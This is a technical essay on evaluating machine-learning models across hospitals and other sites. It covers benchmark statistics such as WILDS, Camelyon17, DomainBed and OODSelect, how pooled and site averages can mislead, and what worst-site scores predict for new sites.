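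Amazon is the only dataset for which Koh and colleagues explicitly compare the spread between sites with the spread expected by chance. The test set has 1,334 new reviewers with 75 reviews each, so the pooled average and the average across reviewers are the same, 71.9%. Accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. The 10th percentile was 53.8%, but chance alone would have put it at 65.4% if the model had been equally accurate for every reviewer.

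Those numbers give a rough estimate of tau. If reviewers' accuracies follow a normal distribution, a 10th percentile 18.1 points below the average implies a standard deviation of about 14 points. Sampling error with 75 reviews contributes about 5 points, and subtracting its variance from the total leaves a tau of about 13 points. The standard deviations over training runs, 0.8 for the 10th percentile and 0.1 for the average, don't measure how much reviewers differ.

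Koh and colleagues split PovertyMap's 23 African countries into training and test countries in five different ways, train once on each split, and report 0.45 (0.06). Here the figure in brackets is the standard deviation over the five splits, so it does reflect differences between places. However, each split tests on four or five countries together, and results for single countries probably vary more.

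### Camelyon17 has one test hospital

Camelyon17 comes closest to the situation of a hospital considering a model from elsewhere. Five hospitals in the Netherlands each supplied ten slides, which are scanned sections of lymph node from breast cancer patients. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into small square patches, and the model predicts whether the centre of each patch contains tumour.

The training data are 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals. A fourth hospital supplies the validation data, 34,904 patches from ten slides, which researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The test data are 85,054 patches from ten slides at a fifth hospital.

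Koh and colleagues tried standard training and three methods designed to handle differences between sites. CORAL pushes the network's internal features towards similar averages and correlations at every hospital. IRM penalises features that would need a different final classifier at each hospital. Group DRO concentrates on the training hospital where the model does worst. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over ten training runs in brackets.

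| Method | Test hospital | Validation hospital | Training hospitals, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.3 (6.4) | 84.9 (3.1) | 93.2 (5.2) |
| CORAL | 59.5 (7.7) | 86.2 (1.4) | 95.4 (3.6) |
| IRM | 64.2 (8.1) | 86.2 (1.4) | 91.6 (7.7) |
| Group DRO | 68.4 (7.3) | 85.5 (2.2) | 93.7 (5.2) |

The 6.4 after the test score for standard training is the spread in accuracy among ten models tested at one hospital. It could be the same whether every hospital in the country gave identical results or their accuracies ranged from 50% to 99%. Tau can't be estimated from a single test hospital because it measures differences between hospitals.

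The spread over runs still matters to a buyer, who receives one model and not the average of ten. If the scores are roughly normal, about one run in six would produce a model with an accuracy below 64% at this hospital. Koh and colleagues could not reliably pick out the good runs from the training and validation data, so they ask for ten runs on this dataset and only three on most others. Once a developer has settled on one model, the variation between runs is gone and a local test can measure that model's performance, but the variation between hospitals remains.

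Sampling error at the test hospital is also larger than it would be with 85,054 independent patches, because the patches come from only ten slides and neighbouring patches share two thirds of their pixels. If the patches were independent, the standard error of an accuracy of 70.3% would be 0.16 points. If a model's accuracy varied from slide to slide with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error with ten equally weighted slides would be about 3 points, 20 times as large.

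Counting the validation hospital as a second test site does not give a useful prediction interval. Standard training scored 84.9% there and 70.3% at the test hospital, a standard deviation of 10.3 points. With only two sites, the more generous version of the prediction-interval formula has a multiplier of 12.7, which makes the interval wider than the whole scale from 0 to 100. The stricter version has no degrees of freedom left, so it cannot produce an interval. The two hospitals are also a poor substitute for a random pair. Koh and colleagues stopped training at the point where accuracy at the validation hospital was highest, which inflates that score, and they chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most different from the rest.

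The methods ranked in opposite orders at the two hospitals. Standard training came last at the validation hospital and first at the test hospital, where it beat CORAL by nearly 11 points. The validation hospital was therefore little help in choosing a method. The validation differences are small enough to be due to random variation in training, so the reversal isn't evidence that doing well at one hospital predicts doing badly at another. Koh and colleagues conclude that testing at a single new hospital may not be enough, because results vary so widely between hospitals.

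In a further experiment, moving one of the ten test slides into the training data raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. The slides could evidently be classified, and a small amount of local data removed much of the shortfall. Differences in how hospitals stain tissue are probably the main cause, since earlier work on similar data found staining to be the largest source of variation.

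These baselines date from 2021 and come from networks trained from scratch, so they are a poor guide to what models can achieve in 2026. WILDS has a separate leaderboard track for Camelyon17 entries that start from pre-trained networks or use techniques designed for colour differences. Later work has also used pre-trained networks. In *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation*, Chi, Gu and colleagues (2024) start from CLIP, a large image model trained on web data, and leave it unchanged. A smaller network uses a few unlabelled images from the new site to produce a set of numbers that adjusts how the system interprets all later images from that site. Chi and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on five large benchmarks, including WILDS.

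Scores on Camelyon17 come from one hospital, so a result of 97% would give no more information about tau than a result of 70%. Years of competition on the same ten slides may also favour methods that happen to suit those slides.

### DomainBed and the spread between four picture styles

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) presents DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets with three to six sites each. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz train on all sites but one, test on the held-out site, and repeat until every site has served as the test site. The headline figure is the plain mean of the resulting accuracies, which is a site average.

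They compared nine training methods in this way, including standard training, and trained 45,900 networks in total. Their main finding was that no method beat standard training by more than one point on average over the seven datasets. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, still cite this result as the reason better methods are needed, and test their own on the same benchmark.

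Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz took unusual care over the luck of training. They repeated the entire study three times, with new settings, new starting values and new divisions of the data, and the ± after each average is the standard error over those repeats. The next table shows this margin for standard training on five of the datasets, along with the spread between sites, calculated from the per-site results in their appendix. (The other two datasets consist of artificially altered handwritten digits.)

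| Dataset | Sites | Average accuracy | Lowest site | Highest site | Standard deviation between sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 4 picture styles | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 77.9 | 97.8 | 9.2 |
| VLCS | 4 photo collections | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 63.3 | 97.6 | 14.5 |
| Office-Home | 4 picture styles | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 53.4 | 77.3 | 11.5 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 camera traps | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 37.6 | 57.9 | 9.0 |
| DomainNet | 6 picture styles | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 12.8 | 60.6 | 20.3 |

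In PACS, a model sorts pictures into seven classes. Its accuracy was 88.1 ± 0.1% on art, 77.9 ± 1.3% on cartoons, 97.8 ± 0.0% on photos and 79.1 ± 0.9% on sketches. The standard error of the average is 0.5 points if only the randomness of training varies. If the four styles are a sample from a larger population of styles, the standard error is the standard deviation of the four accuracies, 9.2 points, divided by the square root of 4, or 4.6 points.

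A prediction interval for a fifth style uses the same steps as for the six hospitals. The four accuracies have logits of 2.00, 1.26, 3.79 and 1.33, with a mean of 2.10 and a variance of 1.39. PACS has nearly 10,000 images, so sampling error is negligible and the variance can be used as tau-squared. The squared standard error of the mean is 1.39/4, or 0.35. Adding this to tau-squared and taking the square root gives 1.32. With K − 1 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 3.182, and the interval on the logit scale runs from −2.10 to 6.29.

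Converted back to accuracy, that interval is 11% to 99.8%. With K − 2 degrees of freedom, it is 3% to nearly 100%. Random guessing among seven classes would be right about 14% of the time, so both intervals run from worse than guessing to almost perfect. Four accuracies are too few to rule out 11% on a fifth style. Few people would expect a result that low, but their expectation comes from general knowledge about pictures and networks.

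The calculation is still optimistic, because it treats art, cartoons, photos and sketches as random draws from a population of styles that is hard to define. The four results also come from four different models, each trained on the other three styles. Someone facing a fifth style would presumably train on all four, which might improve performance.

One procedure that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz test for choosing a model's settings is to hold out each training site in turn and keep the settings with the best average score on the held-out sites. They note that this procedure aims for the best expected performance and assumes that the training and test sites come from one common distribution over sites, which is close to what statisticians call exchangeability.

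In DomainBed's defence, its small margins are more relevant to comparing methods than to forecasting. Every method is tested on the same sites, so a difficult site lowers all the scores, and much of the spread between sites cancels out when methods are compared. The comparison then depends on whether the difference between two methods is stable from site to site, and the ± does not measure that either.

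On Terra Incognita, Mixup (which trains on blends of images from different sites) averaged 48.9 ± 0.8, against 47.2 ± 0.4 for standard training. Based on these margins, the gain of 1.7 points has a standard error of about 0.9, which suggests but does not establish that Mixup is better. Its advantage at the four cameras was 9.8, −1.4, 0.6 and −2.4 points, so the whole average gain comes from one camera. If the cameras are treated as the sample, the standard error is 2.8 points, which is larger than the gain. These results give someone installing a fifth camera little reason to prefer either method.

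### Datasets that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues' first criterion for including a dataset in WILDS was that the shift must cause a substantial loss of performance. This makes sense for a benchmark, since researchers can't develop methods to close a gap that isn't there. But it also means the ten gaps in the table can't be used to estimate how often moving a model to new sites lowers its performance. That estimate would require datasets chosen without regard to whether performance fell.

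Koh and colleagues list several candidate datasets that they examined and rejected. Performance fell only modestly under many of the shifts they tried between product categories and over time in Amazon reviews, and between users and over time in Yelp reviews. They also left out a dataset on recognising objects from cars in different locations, because the shift caused no appreciable drop. The list is evidence that some shifts are fairly harmless, though it isn't a representative sample either.

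Another rejected dataset shows how a benchmark gap differs from a deployment failure. It contains records of pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and the task is to predict whether they had one. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and between locations. Training a model specifically on the groups or places with the worst results did not help, so Koh and colleagues attributed the differences to noisier data, possibly a product of biased policing, rather than to distribution shift. (They oppose the policy and any use of such models to improve it.) The dataset therefore did not meet the criterion for WILDS, but a model could still fail in those places under the definition of deployment failure, which requires only that performance fall below a fixed level.

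The same distinction applies within GlobalWheat. When Koh and colleagues put half of the images from each test session into the training data, accuracy for one Maricopa session rose from 16.0% to 34.7%. The shift accounts for that 18.7-point difference, but both accuracies would be too low for a wheat breeder who needed 50%.

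## What does an average hide, and when is it the right figure?

Most of the benchmark scores in the last section are averages, and clinical papers usually report an average first too. An average can mislead because of how it weights sites, because pooling makes AUROC compare patients from different hospitals, or because one site's figure combines patients on whom the model behaves very differently. An average is still the right figure for some decisions.

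### Average patients and average hospitals

For accuracy, the gap between the pooled average (for the average patient) and the site average (for the average hospital) is:

pooled average − site average = (covariance of site size and accuracy) / (mean site size)

The two averages are equal when accuracy is unrelated to site size. When the model does better at large sites, as it did at the six invented hospitals, the pooled average is higher.

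A test may draw a different share of its patients from each site than the model would see in practice. Suppose a region has one large hospital that treats 9,000 relevant patients a year and nine small ones that treat 1,000 each. A model is right for 92% of patients at the large hospital and 80% at each small one. Ignoring sampling error, the pooled average depends on the share of test records that come from the large hospital.

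| Records tested | Pooled average | Site average |
|---|---|---|
| All 18,000 patients | 0.860 | 0.812 |
| 500 from each hospital | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| 9,000 from the large hospital, 100 from each small one | 0.909 | 0.812 |

Only the first pooled average describes the region's patients. The third could easily arise if the large hospital had a research database and the small ones did not. Anyone with the per-site accuracies can correct the pooled average by weighting each hospital by the number of patients it treats instead of the number of records it supplied. This gives 0.860 in all three cases.

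### Why pooled AUROC can exceed the AUROC at every hospital

Pooled accuracy always lies between the lowest and highest site accuracies, but pooled AUROC can fall outside the range of site AUROCs. AUROC is calculated from pairs of patients, and pooling adds pairs of patients from different hospitals.

Suppose a model has learned to recognise which of two hospitals a patient attends, and nothing else.

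| Hospital | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Model's output for every patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 800 | 200 | 0.8 |
| Y | 200 | 800 | 0.2 |

Within each hospital all patients get the same output, so every pair is a tie. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.5 at both hospitals and the model is useless to a doctor at either.

Pooling the data gives 1,000 patients with the disease and 1,000 without, or one million pairs. In 640,000 of them, the patient with the disease is at X and the other is at Y, so the model ranks them correctly. It ranks 40,000 pairs the wrong way round and ties on the remaining 320,000. Each tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16, or 0.80. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because the model's output at each hospital equals the disease rate there.

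In general, when *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same hospital:

pooled AUROC = *w* × (AUROC for same-hospital pairs) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC for different-hospital pairs)

In the example, *w* is 0.32. With 50 hospitals of equal size and equal disease rates, *w* would be 0.02, so the pooled figure would barely reflect how well the model separates patients within a hospital.

Pooling can also make a model look worse. Suppose two hospitals have the same number of patients and each has a disease rate of 50%. A model ranks patients perfectly within each hospital, but a difference in equipment makes every score at one hospital higher than every score at the other. The AUROC is 1 at each hospital and 0.75 when the patients are pooled.

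The pooled figure is appropriate for a service that puts patients from all its hospitals into a single queue, where which hospital a patient comes from is legitimate information about risk. But at a new hospital, the model has no learned disease rate to rely on.

### A study of Parkinson's disease and gait

Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization in Parkinson's Gait Classification*, examined a real dataset with nearly this structure. It contains pressure-sensitive walkway measurements from 65 patients with Parkinson's disease and 68 controls without it. One site supplied 49 patients and no controls, another supplied 49 controls and no patients, and only the third, in Seattle, supplied both, with 16 patients and 19 controls.

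A model using 159 gait measurements had a pooled AUROC of 0.882. No participant appeared in both the training and test data, which is the usual safeguard against an inflated result. But a model using only each person's site scored 0.955. A model using site, age and sex scored 0.953, and adding the gait measurements did not improve it (0.950).

Site is so powerful here because 93% of the pairs of a patient and a control compare people from different sites. There are 65 × 68, or 4,420, pairs in total, and only the 16 × 19, or 304, from Seattle have both members at the same site.

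When Sifat and colleagues trained and tested a model within Seattle alone, the AUROC was 0.668, with a confidence interval from 0.477 to 0.836. A model trained at the other two sites and tested in Seattle scored 0.576 (0.375 to 0.770). Both intervals run from below chance (0.5) to fairly useful performance. The model trained in Seattle also had data from very few people, which would lower its score even if gait were informative. The study is therefore strong evidence that the pooled 0.882 can't be trusted, but weak evidence on how informative gait is about Parkinson's disease.

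Sifat and colleagues recommend tabulating diagnoses by site before building a model, testing a model that predicts diagnosis from site alone, and reporting AUROC within each site that has both groups. Averaging those within-site figures, as the clinical meta-analyses described earlier do, avoids comparisons between hospitals.

### Accuracy on the line

Even a figure from a single hospital is an average over its patients. Machine-learning researchers have had reason not to worry much about this, because Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models that were more accurate on data like their training data were usually also more accurate on data from elsewhere.

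They trained many models on the same data, varying the model type, settings and length of training. They then plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its out-of-distribution accuracy, for more than 3,000 models in all. Both axes used the probit scale, which, like the logit scale, stretches out differences near 0 and 1. On this scale the points often fell close to a straight line.

A straight line explained 99.7% of the variation for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a newly gathered set of similar photographs. It explained 98.4% for the FMoW satellite images in WILDS. For the iWildCam camera-trap images, it explained 88% for models first trained on a large general image collection and 54% for models trained from scratch.

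Accuracy still fell on the new data, but the models kept roughly the same order. Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical case in which this happens. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points. In the new data, the distance between the clouds' centres is multiplied by α, their width is multiplied by γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. For models that separate the classes with a flat boundary, and when there are many features:

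probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5% and one with 90% falls to about 81.5%. This result holds only if the random direction is unrelated to the features the models rely on. When better models get part of their advantage from a feature that is misleading at the new site, the line can bend or even slope downwards.

### Where the line breaks down

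Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with one test hospital, models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals were between about 50% and 95% accurate at the test hospital. Averaging the results for each type of model over ten training runs did not remove this scatter.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found a downward slope in the same dataset. They started with ten networks trained by the makers of WILDS and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random starts and for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, longer retraining raised accuracy slightly at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models with ten passes,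 so earlier studies could have missed it by combining models this way. They found inverse relationships to varying degrees in four of five other datasets. In such cases, choosing a model by its in-distribution accuracy would miss the best model for the new data.

Shortcuts in the training data are one reason a good average can hide poor accuracy on a minority of cases. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which 90% of cases came from a majority group and 10% from a minority. In one, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so a model could do well by recognising the background. Accuracy on the minority followed a curve when plotted against accuracy on the majority, and the curve bent more when the shortcuts were stronger. Over part of the range, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on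 the minority.

An average can hide a model's poor performance on a minority if the minority has little weight. Suppose one model is 5 points better than another on the majority and 20 points worse on the minority. It is 2.5 points better overall with a 90:10 mix, but 7.5 points worse with the 50:50 mix that Liang and colleagues used as new data.

Wrong labels can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on a version of FMoW with an artificial link between region and type of object, and gave images wrong labels with probability 0.5. Among models that fitted all these labels, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy on the standard test images. The relationship was positive when the labels were clean, and weakly positive when the models did not fully fit the wrong labels.

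These exceptions also raise the possibility that the line reflects the choice of benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which new data will expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked had the line, which suggests that those benchmarks are poor tests of whether a model avoids shortcuts.

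### How OODSelect searches inside a test site

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a positive relationship over a whole test site could hide a negative one among some of its patients. Their paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduces a search method called OODSelect.

The method takes a large set of models trained on the same data and tests each one on every example from the new site. The results form a matrix with one row per model and one column per example. An entry is 1 if the model got that example right and 0 if it did not.

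| Model | Accuracy at training hospitals | Right on images 1–7 | Right on images 8–10 | Accuracy on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| Q | 80% | 4 | 2 | 60% |
| R | 90% | 7 | 1 | 80% |

Over all ten images, the models rank in the same order at the new hospital as they did at the training hospitals. On images 8 to 10, that order is reversed.

With tens of thousands of images, nobody can check every subset. OODSelect instead gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise:

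correlation(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ × (*S* − sum of the weights)²

The correlation is across models, on the probit scale. *S* is the target number of images. The second term penalises subsets of the wrong size, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among its results and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation. They also made several comparisons to rule out simpler explanations:

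- Random subsets of the same size generally kept the strong positive correlation.
- The images that the most models got wrong usually had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone did not explain the result.
- For chest X-rays, the negative correlation weakened but remained when the final test used different families of models from the search.
- Rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, checked whether a few unusual models were responsible.

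### The chest X-ray and Camelyon17 results

Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from another institution. Over all the test images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the original collections and their accuracy on the new images was 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 test images, 77% of the total, they plot a correlation of −0.60.

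Salaudeen and colleagues' appendix reports a weaker correlation for a subset of 55,000 images, −0.46 with a standard error of 0.14. The correlation was −0.83 for 50,000 images and −0.02 for 60,000, so the evidence for a negative relationship is stronger at 50,000 than at 55,000. The table uses the appendix figures and shows, for each dataset, the largest listed subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

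| Dataset | Correlation, all examples | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
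| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions don't change when they use rank correlation. That holds for most of the table, but for PACS and hospital 5 the rank correlation is positive, so a minority of unusual models probably produced the negative figure in each case. At hospital 5, the largest subset for which both measures are clearly negative has 15,000 images, about 10% of the total. At hospital 4, the largest such subset has 30,000, or 23%.

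Whether models' scores on Camelyon17 fall along a line evidently depends on which hospital researchers leave out and which models they train. Miller and colleagues found scatter, while the correlations over all the Camelyon17 images were 0.99 and 0.80. The models were different, and we can tell from the number of images that hospitals 4 and 5 are not the validation and test hospitals in WILDS.

### Does the search guarantee its own result?

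One objection is that a search for a subset with a negative correlation will find one, because thousands of images will always include some that weaker models happen to get right and stronger models get wrong.

Salaudeen and colleagues reply that such a subset need not exist, particularly a large one. The search can choose images but can't change the models or their in-distribution accuracies, so it can succeed only if there are groups of images on which the better models tend to do worse. They add that subsets of different sizes, found in separate searches, overlapped more than expected by chance.

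Their best evidence is that the pattern held in models that were not used in the search. If it were random noise in individual predictions, it would have disappeared in those models, so the simplest form of the objection fails.

However, the final test used held-out models on the same images as the search, so it shows that other models repeat the pattern on those images, not that a similar group exists among the hospital's next patients. A stronger test would define a group using half the patients and check the correlation in the other half. The available descriptions of the chest X-ray subset are too imprecise for this. A label for certain conditions of the lung's lining applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of all the test images, and this difference is far too small to identify who belongs to the subset.

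Some of the selected images may also have wrong labels. If a label is wrong, a better model is more likely to give a different answer and be marked wrong. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, had earlier studied individual images in a similar way and concluded that wrong or ambiguous labels explain some of these reversals but not all. In one photograph labelled "Dalmatian", only the more accurate models detected a football next to the dog, which led them to the wrong answer.

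A few images can also cause the reversal in a large subset. An image that every model gets right adds the same amount to every model's score, so including it hardly affects the correlation. In the invented example, adding 20 such images to images 8 to 10 would give a subset of 23 on which P, Q and R scored 100%, 96% and 91%. The order would still be perfectly reversed, but only because of the original three images. The 55,000 X-rays may likewise include many on which better models do no worse.

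A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. Better X-ray models could gain 20 points on the 16,433 images outside the subset, lose 3 points on the 55,000 inside it, and still gain about 2 points overall. Kaplun and colleagues do report the size of the loss. A 20% improvement in ordinary test accuracy went with a drop of nearly 20% on the 1,000 photographs they selected.

In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. That claim is much stronger than the correlations support. A correlation of −0.46 across models does not mean that the top model comes last, let alone that it fails on each of those patients.

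The subsets were not difficult for every kind of model either. General vision-language models, which were not trained specifically for these tasks, had strongly positive correlations on the subsets, including 0.94 for the chest X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as a sign of robustness, since the old and new data may be equally unfamiliar, or equally familiar, to these models.

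Salaudeen and colleagues write in their published conference abstract that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of combining different examples; another version says "is often". The evidence supports the more cautious "can be". An average at one hospital can hide a group of patients on whom models that are better on average do worse, but it isn't yet clear how often such groups are large, badly served and recognisable in advance.

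### When the average is the right figure

Suppose the region with ten hospitals must choose one model for all of them. The current model, with 92% accuracy at the large hospital and 80% at the small ones, makes 2,520 errors a year among 18,000 patients. Another model, with 84% accuracy everywhere, would make 2,880. If every error does the same harm, the current model is better by 360 errors a year. The patient-weighted average is then enough to choose between them, because the spread between hospitals doesn't affect the total.

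The region might still prefer the rival, which would make 360 fewer errors a year at the small hospitals but 720 more at the large one. That would be a judgement about fairness or minimum standards, and the average accurately reflects the net increase of 360 errors a year.

The same reasoning applies to patients within a hospital. If a hospital must use one X-ray model for everyone and all errors are equally harmful, it should choose the one with the highest overall accuracy, even if OODSelect finds a group on which other models do better. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge a related view, that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds over all the new data. They answer that a bias common to the training and test data can look harmless in the overall figure while harming the people it affects. Both points can be true, because a model can make the fewest errors overall and still concentrate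 them in one group.

Averages are also easier to estimate than the low end of the distribution. Suppose true accuracy is normally distributed across hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points, and researchers test 20 hospitals with negligible sampling error at each. The standard error is 1.1 points for the site average and about 1.9 points for the 10th percentile, read directly from the ranked results. The lowest of the 20 accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points across different sets of 20 hospitals. A comparison of two models at the low end therefore needs many more hospitals to be as reliable as a comparison of their averages.

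An average over all hospitals is not enough when each hospital can decide for itself whether to use the model. Suppose doctors in the region are right 85% of the time without it. Using the model everywhere raises accuracy to 86%, or 180 more correct diagnoses a year, so on average it is better to adopt it. Using it only at the large hospital would give 630 more, because the model is less accurate than the doctors at the other nine.

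## What does the worst tested site say about the next one?

A hospital deciding for itself whether to use a model needs to know how badly the model might do there. How well the lowest score among the tested sites predicts the model's performance at the next site depends on how many sites researchers tested and how many patients each one supplied.

### Why machine learning adopted worst-group scores

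Worst-site scores came into machine learning largely through work on groups of people or images within one dataset. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) showed how much an average over such groups can hide. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can do well by recognising the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

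A network trained in the standard way correctly classified 97.3% of test images with the same mix of groups as the training data, but only 60.0% of those in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise hair colour and blond men were rare, average accuracy was 94.8% and the worst group's accuracy was 41.1%. A gap like this is a question of fairness when the groups are sexes or ethnic groups.

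Sagawa and colleagues also wanted to train models that do better in the worst group. Their method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), chooses the model that minimises

largest, over groups *g*, of the average loss in group *g*

where the loss is the penalty for errors during training. A model with a low value does reasonably well on every mixture of the groups.

At first, the method did not improve accuracy on the worst group of faces. The network had fitted every training image, so almost no loss was left in any group for the method to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large network weights, worst-group accuracy reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on the faces, and average accuracy was only about one point below that of standard training.

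People who train models to do well on the worst group naturally evaluate them on that group too. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of models that rely on misleading cues, describes worst-group accuracy as the most common measure of robustness to such cues.

In these uses, the list of groups is complete. Waterbirds, for example, has only four combinations of bird and background, so there is no unseen group to predict. But tested hospitals are usually a small sample of the hospitals that might use a model. Group DRO protects only against mixtures of the groups it trained on, and it did no better than standard training at the new hospital in Camelyon17.

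### A collapse on one task out of four

Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025), in *REVELIO*, give an example of what a worst-site score can show. They trained networks to use signals such as heartbeat, skin response and eye movement to predict whether a task was placing a low or high demand on a person. The data cover 83 people and four tasks: a memory test, a driving simulator and two video games. Each task counts as a site here, although moving from a memory test to driving is a different kind of change from moving between hospitals.

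Oppelt and colleagues trained a network on three of the four tasks and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each task. They compared each result with that of a network trained on the target task. No participant appeared in both the training and test data.

| Task left out | AUROC, trained on this task | AUROC, trained on the other tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory test | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.053 |
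| *Overcooked! 2* | 0.784 | 0.719 | 0.065 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 0.878 | 0.786 | 0.092 |
| Driving simulator | 0.879 | 0.411 | 0.468 |

A smaller network lost between 0.05 and 0.07 on the first three tasks and 0.48 on driving. Sampling error can't explain the larger network's loss on driving, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.53.

The network did worse than guessing on driving. The worst-site score shows this, while the mean of the four transfer results, 0.66, suggests a weak but usable model.

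But it shows this only because driving was among the tested tasks. With only the other three results, the worst score would have been 0.713, and driving, as the next task, would have scored 0.30 lower. A prediction interval would not have been much better. Calculated from those three results on the logit scale, it runs from 0.49 to 0.89 with K − 1 degrees of freedom, which excludes driving's score. With K − 2, it runs from 0.10 to 0.99, which excludes almost nothing.

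### The chance that the next site is worse

Each of the four tasks can be treated in turn as the next one, with the other three as the tested tasks. In exactly one of these four cases, the next task has a worse result than all three tested tasks. This is true of any four results without ties.

This gives a general rule. Suppose researchers have tested K sites and a new one is exchangeable with them (another draw from the same population). Each of the K + 1 sites is then equally likely to have the lowest true performance. Setting sampling error aside, the chance that the new site is worse than the worst tested one is

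1/(K + 1)

The rule holds whatever the shape of the distribution. With one tested site, the chance that the next site does worse than any tested so far is one half, and with four it is one fifth. For a seventh hospital after the six invented ones, it is one in seven, or 14%. It falls to 5% with 19 sites, far more than most studies have, and to 3% with 32, the number of institutions in one large test of tumour segmentation models.

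A vendor usually plans to sell to more than one new customer. If a model tested at K sites goes to *m* new ones, the chance that at least one new site is worse than every tested site is *m*/(K + *m*), because the lowest-scoring of all K + *m* sites is equally likely to be any of them. With six tested hospitals and six new ones, the chance is 50%.

The rule gives an average over all the sets of sites that researchers might have tested. With four sites, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four come from the better half of hospitals. In that case, the next hospital is more likely than not to be worse than the worst one tested, and researchers could not tell this from the four scores. The rule also does not show how much worse a new site might be, because it counts a site that is worse by 0.01 the same as one that is worse by 0.30.

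### Why the worst score falls as sites are added

Testing more sites makes the next site less likely to score below the worst tested one, but it also tends to lower that worst score. Suppose true accuracy is normally distributed across hospitals with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation (tau) of 0.05, and sampling error is negligible.

| Sites tested | Chance that the next site is worse than the worst tested | Expected worst-site score |
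|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.77 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 32 | 3% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.72 |

The model is the same in every row, but someone who compared its worst-site score of 0.80 on a four-site benchmark with its 0.75 on a 32-site benchmark might conclude that the second benchmark was harder or that the model had got worse. In WILDS, the FMoW score is the lowest of five regional accuracies, and the CivilComments score is the lowest of 16 accuracies. If both sets of accuracies were normally distributed with the same spread, the lowest of five would be, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 16 about 1.8.

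Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, discuss this effect in a benchmark that can have hundreds of groups. Each group contains pictures of one subject in one artistic style, so two subjects and two styles make four groups, and eight of each make 64. They give the expected minimum as the mean minus the standard deviation times √(2 × ln(number of groups)). This approximation is meant for large numbers of normally distributed groups. For four groups, it puts the expected minimum 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, but the correct figure is 1.03.

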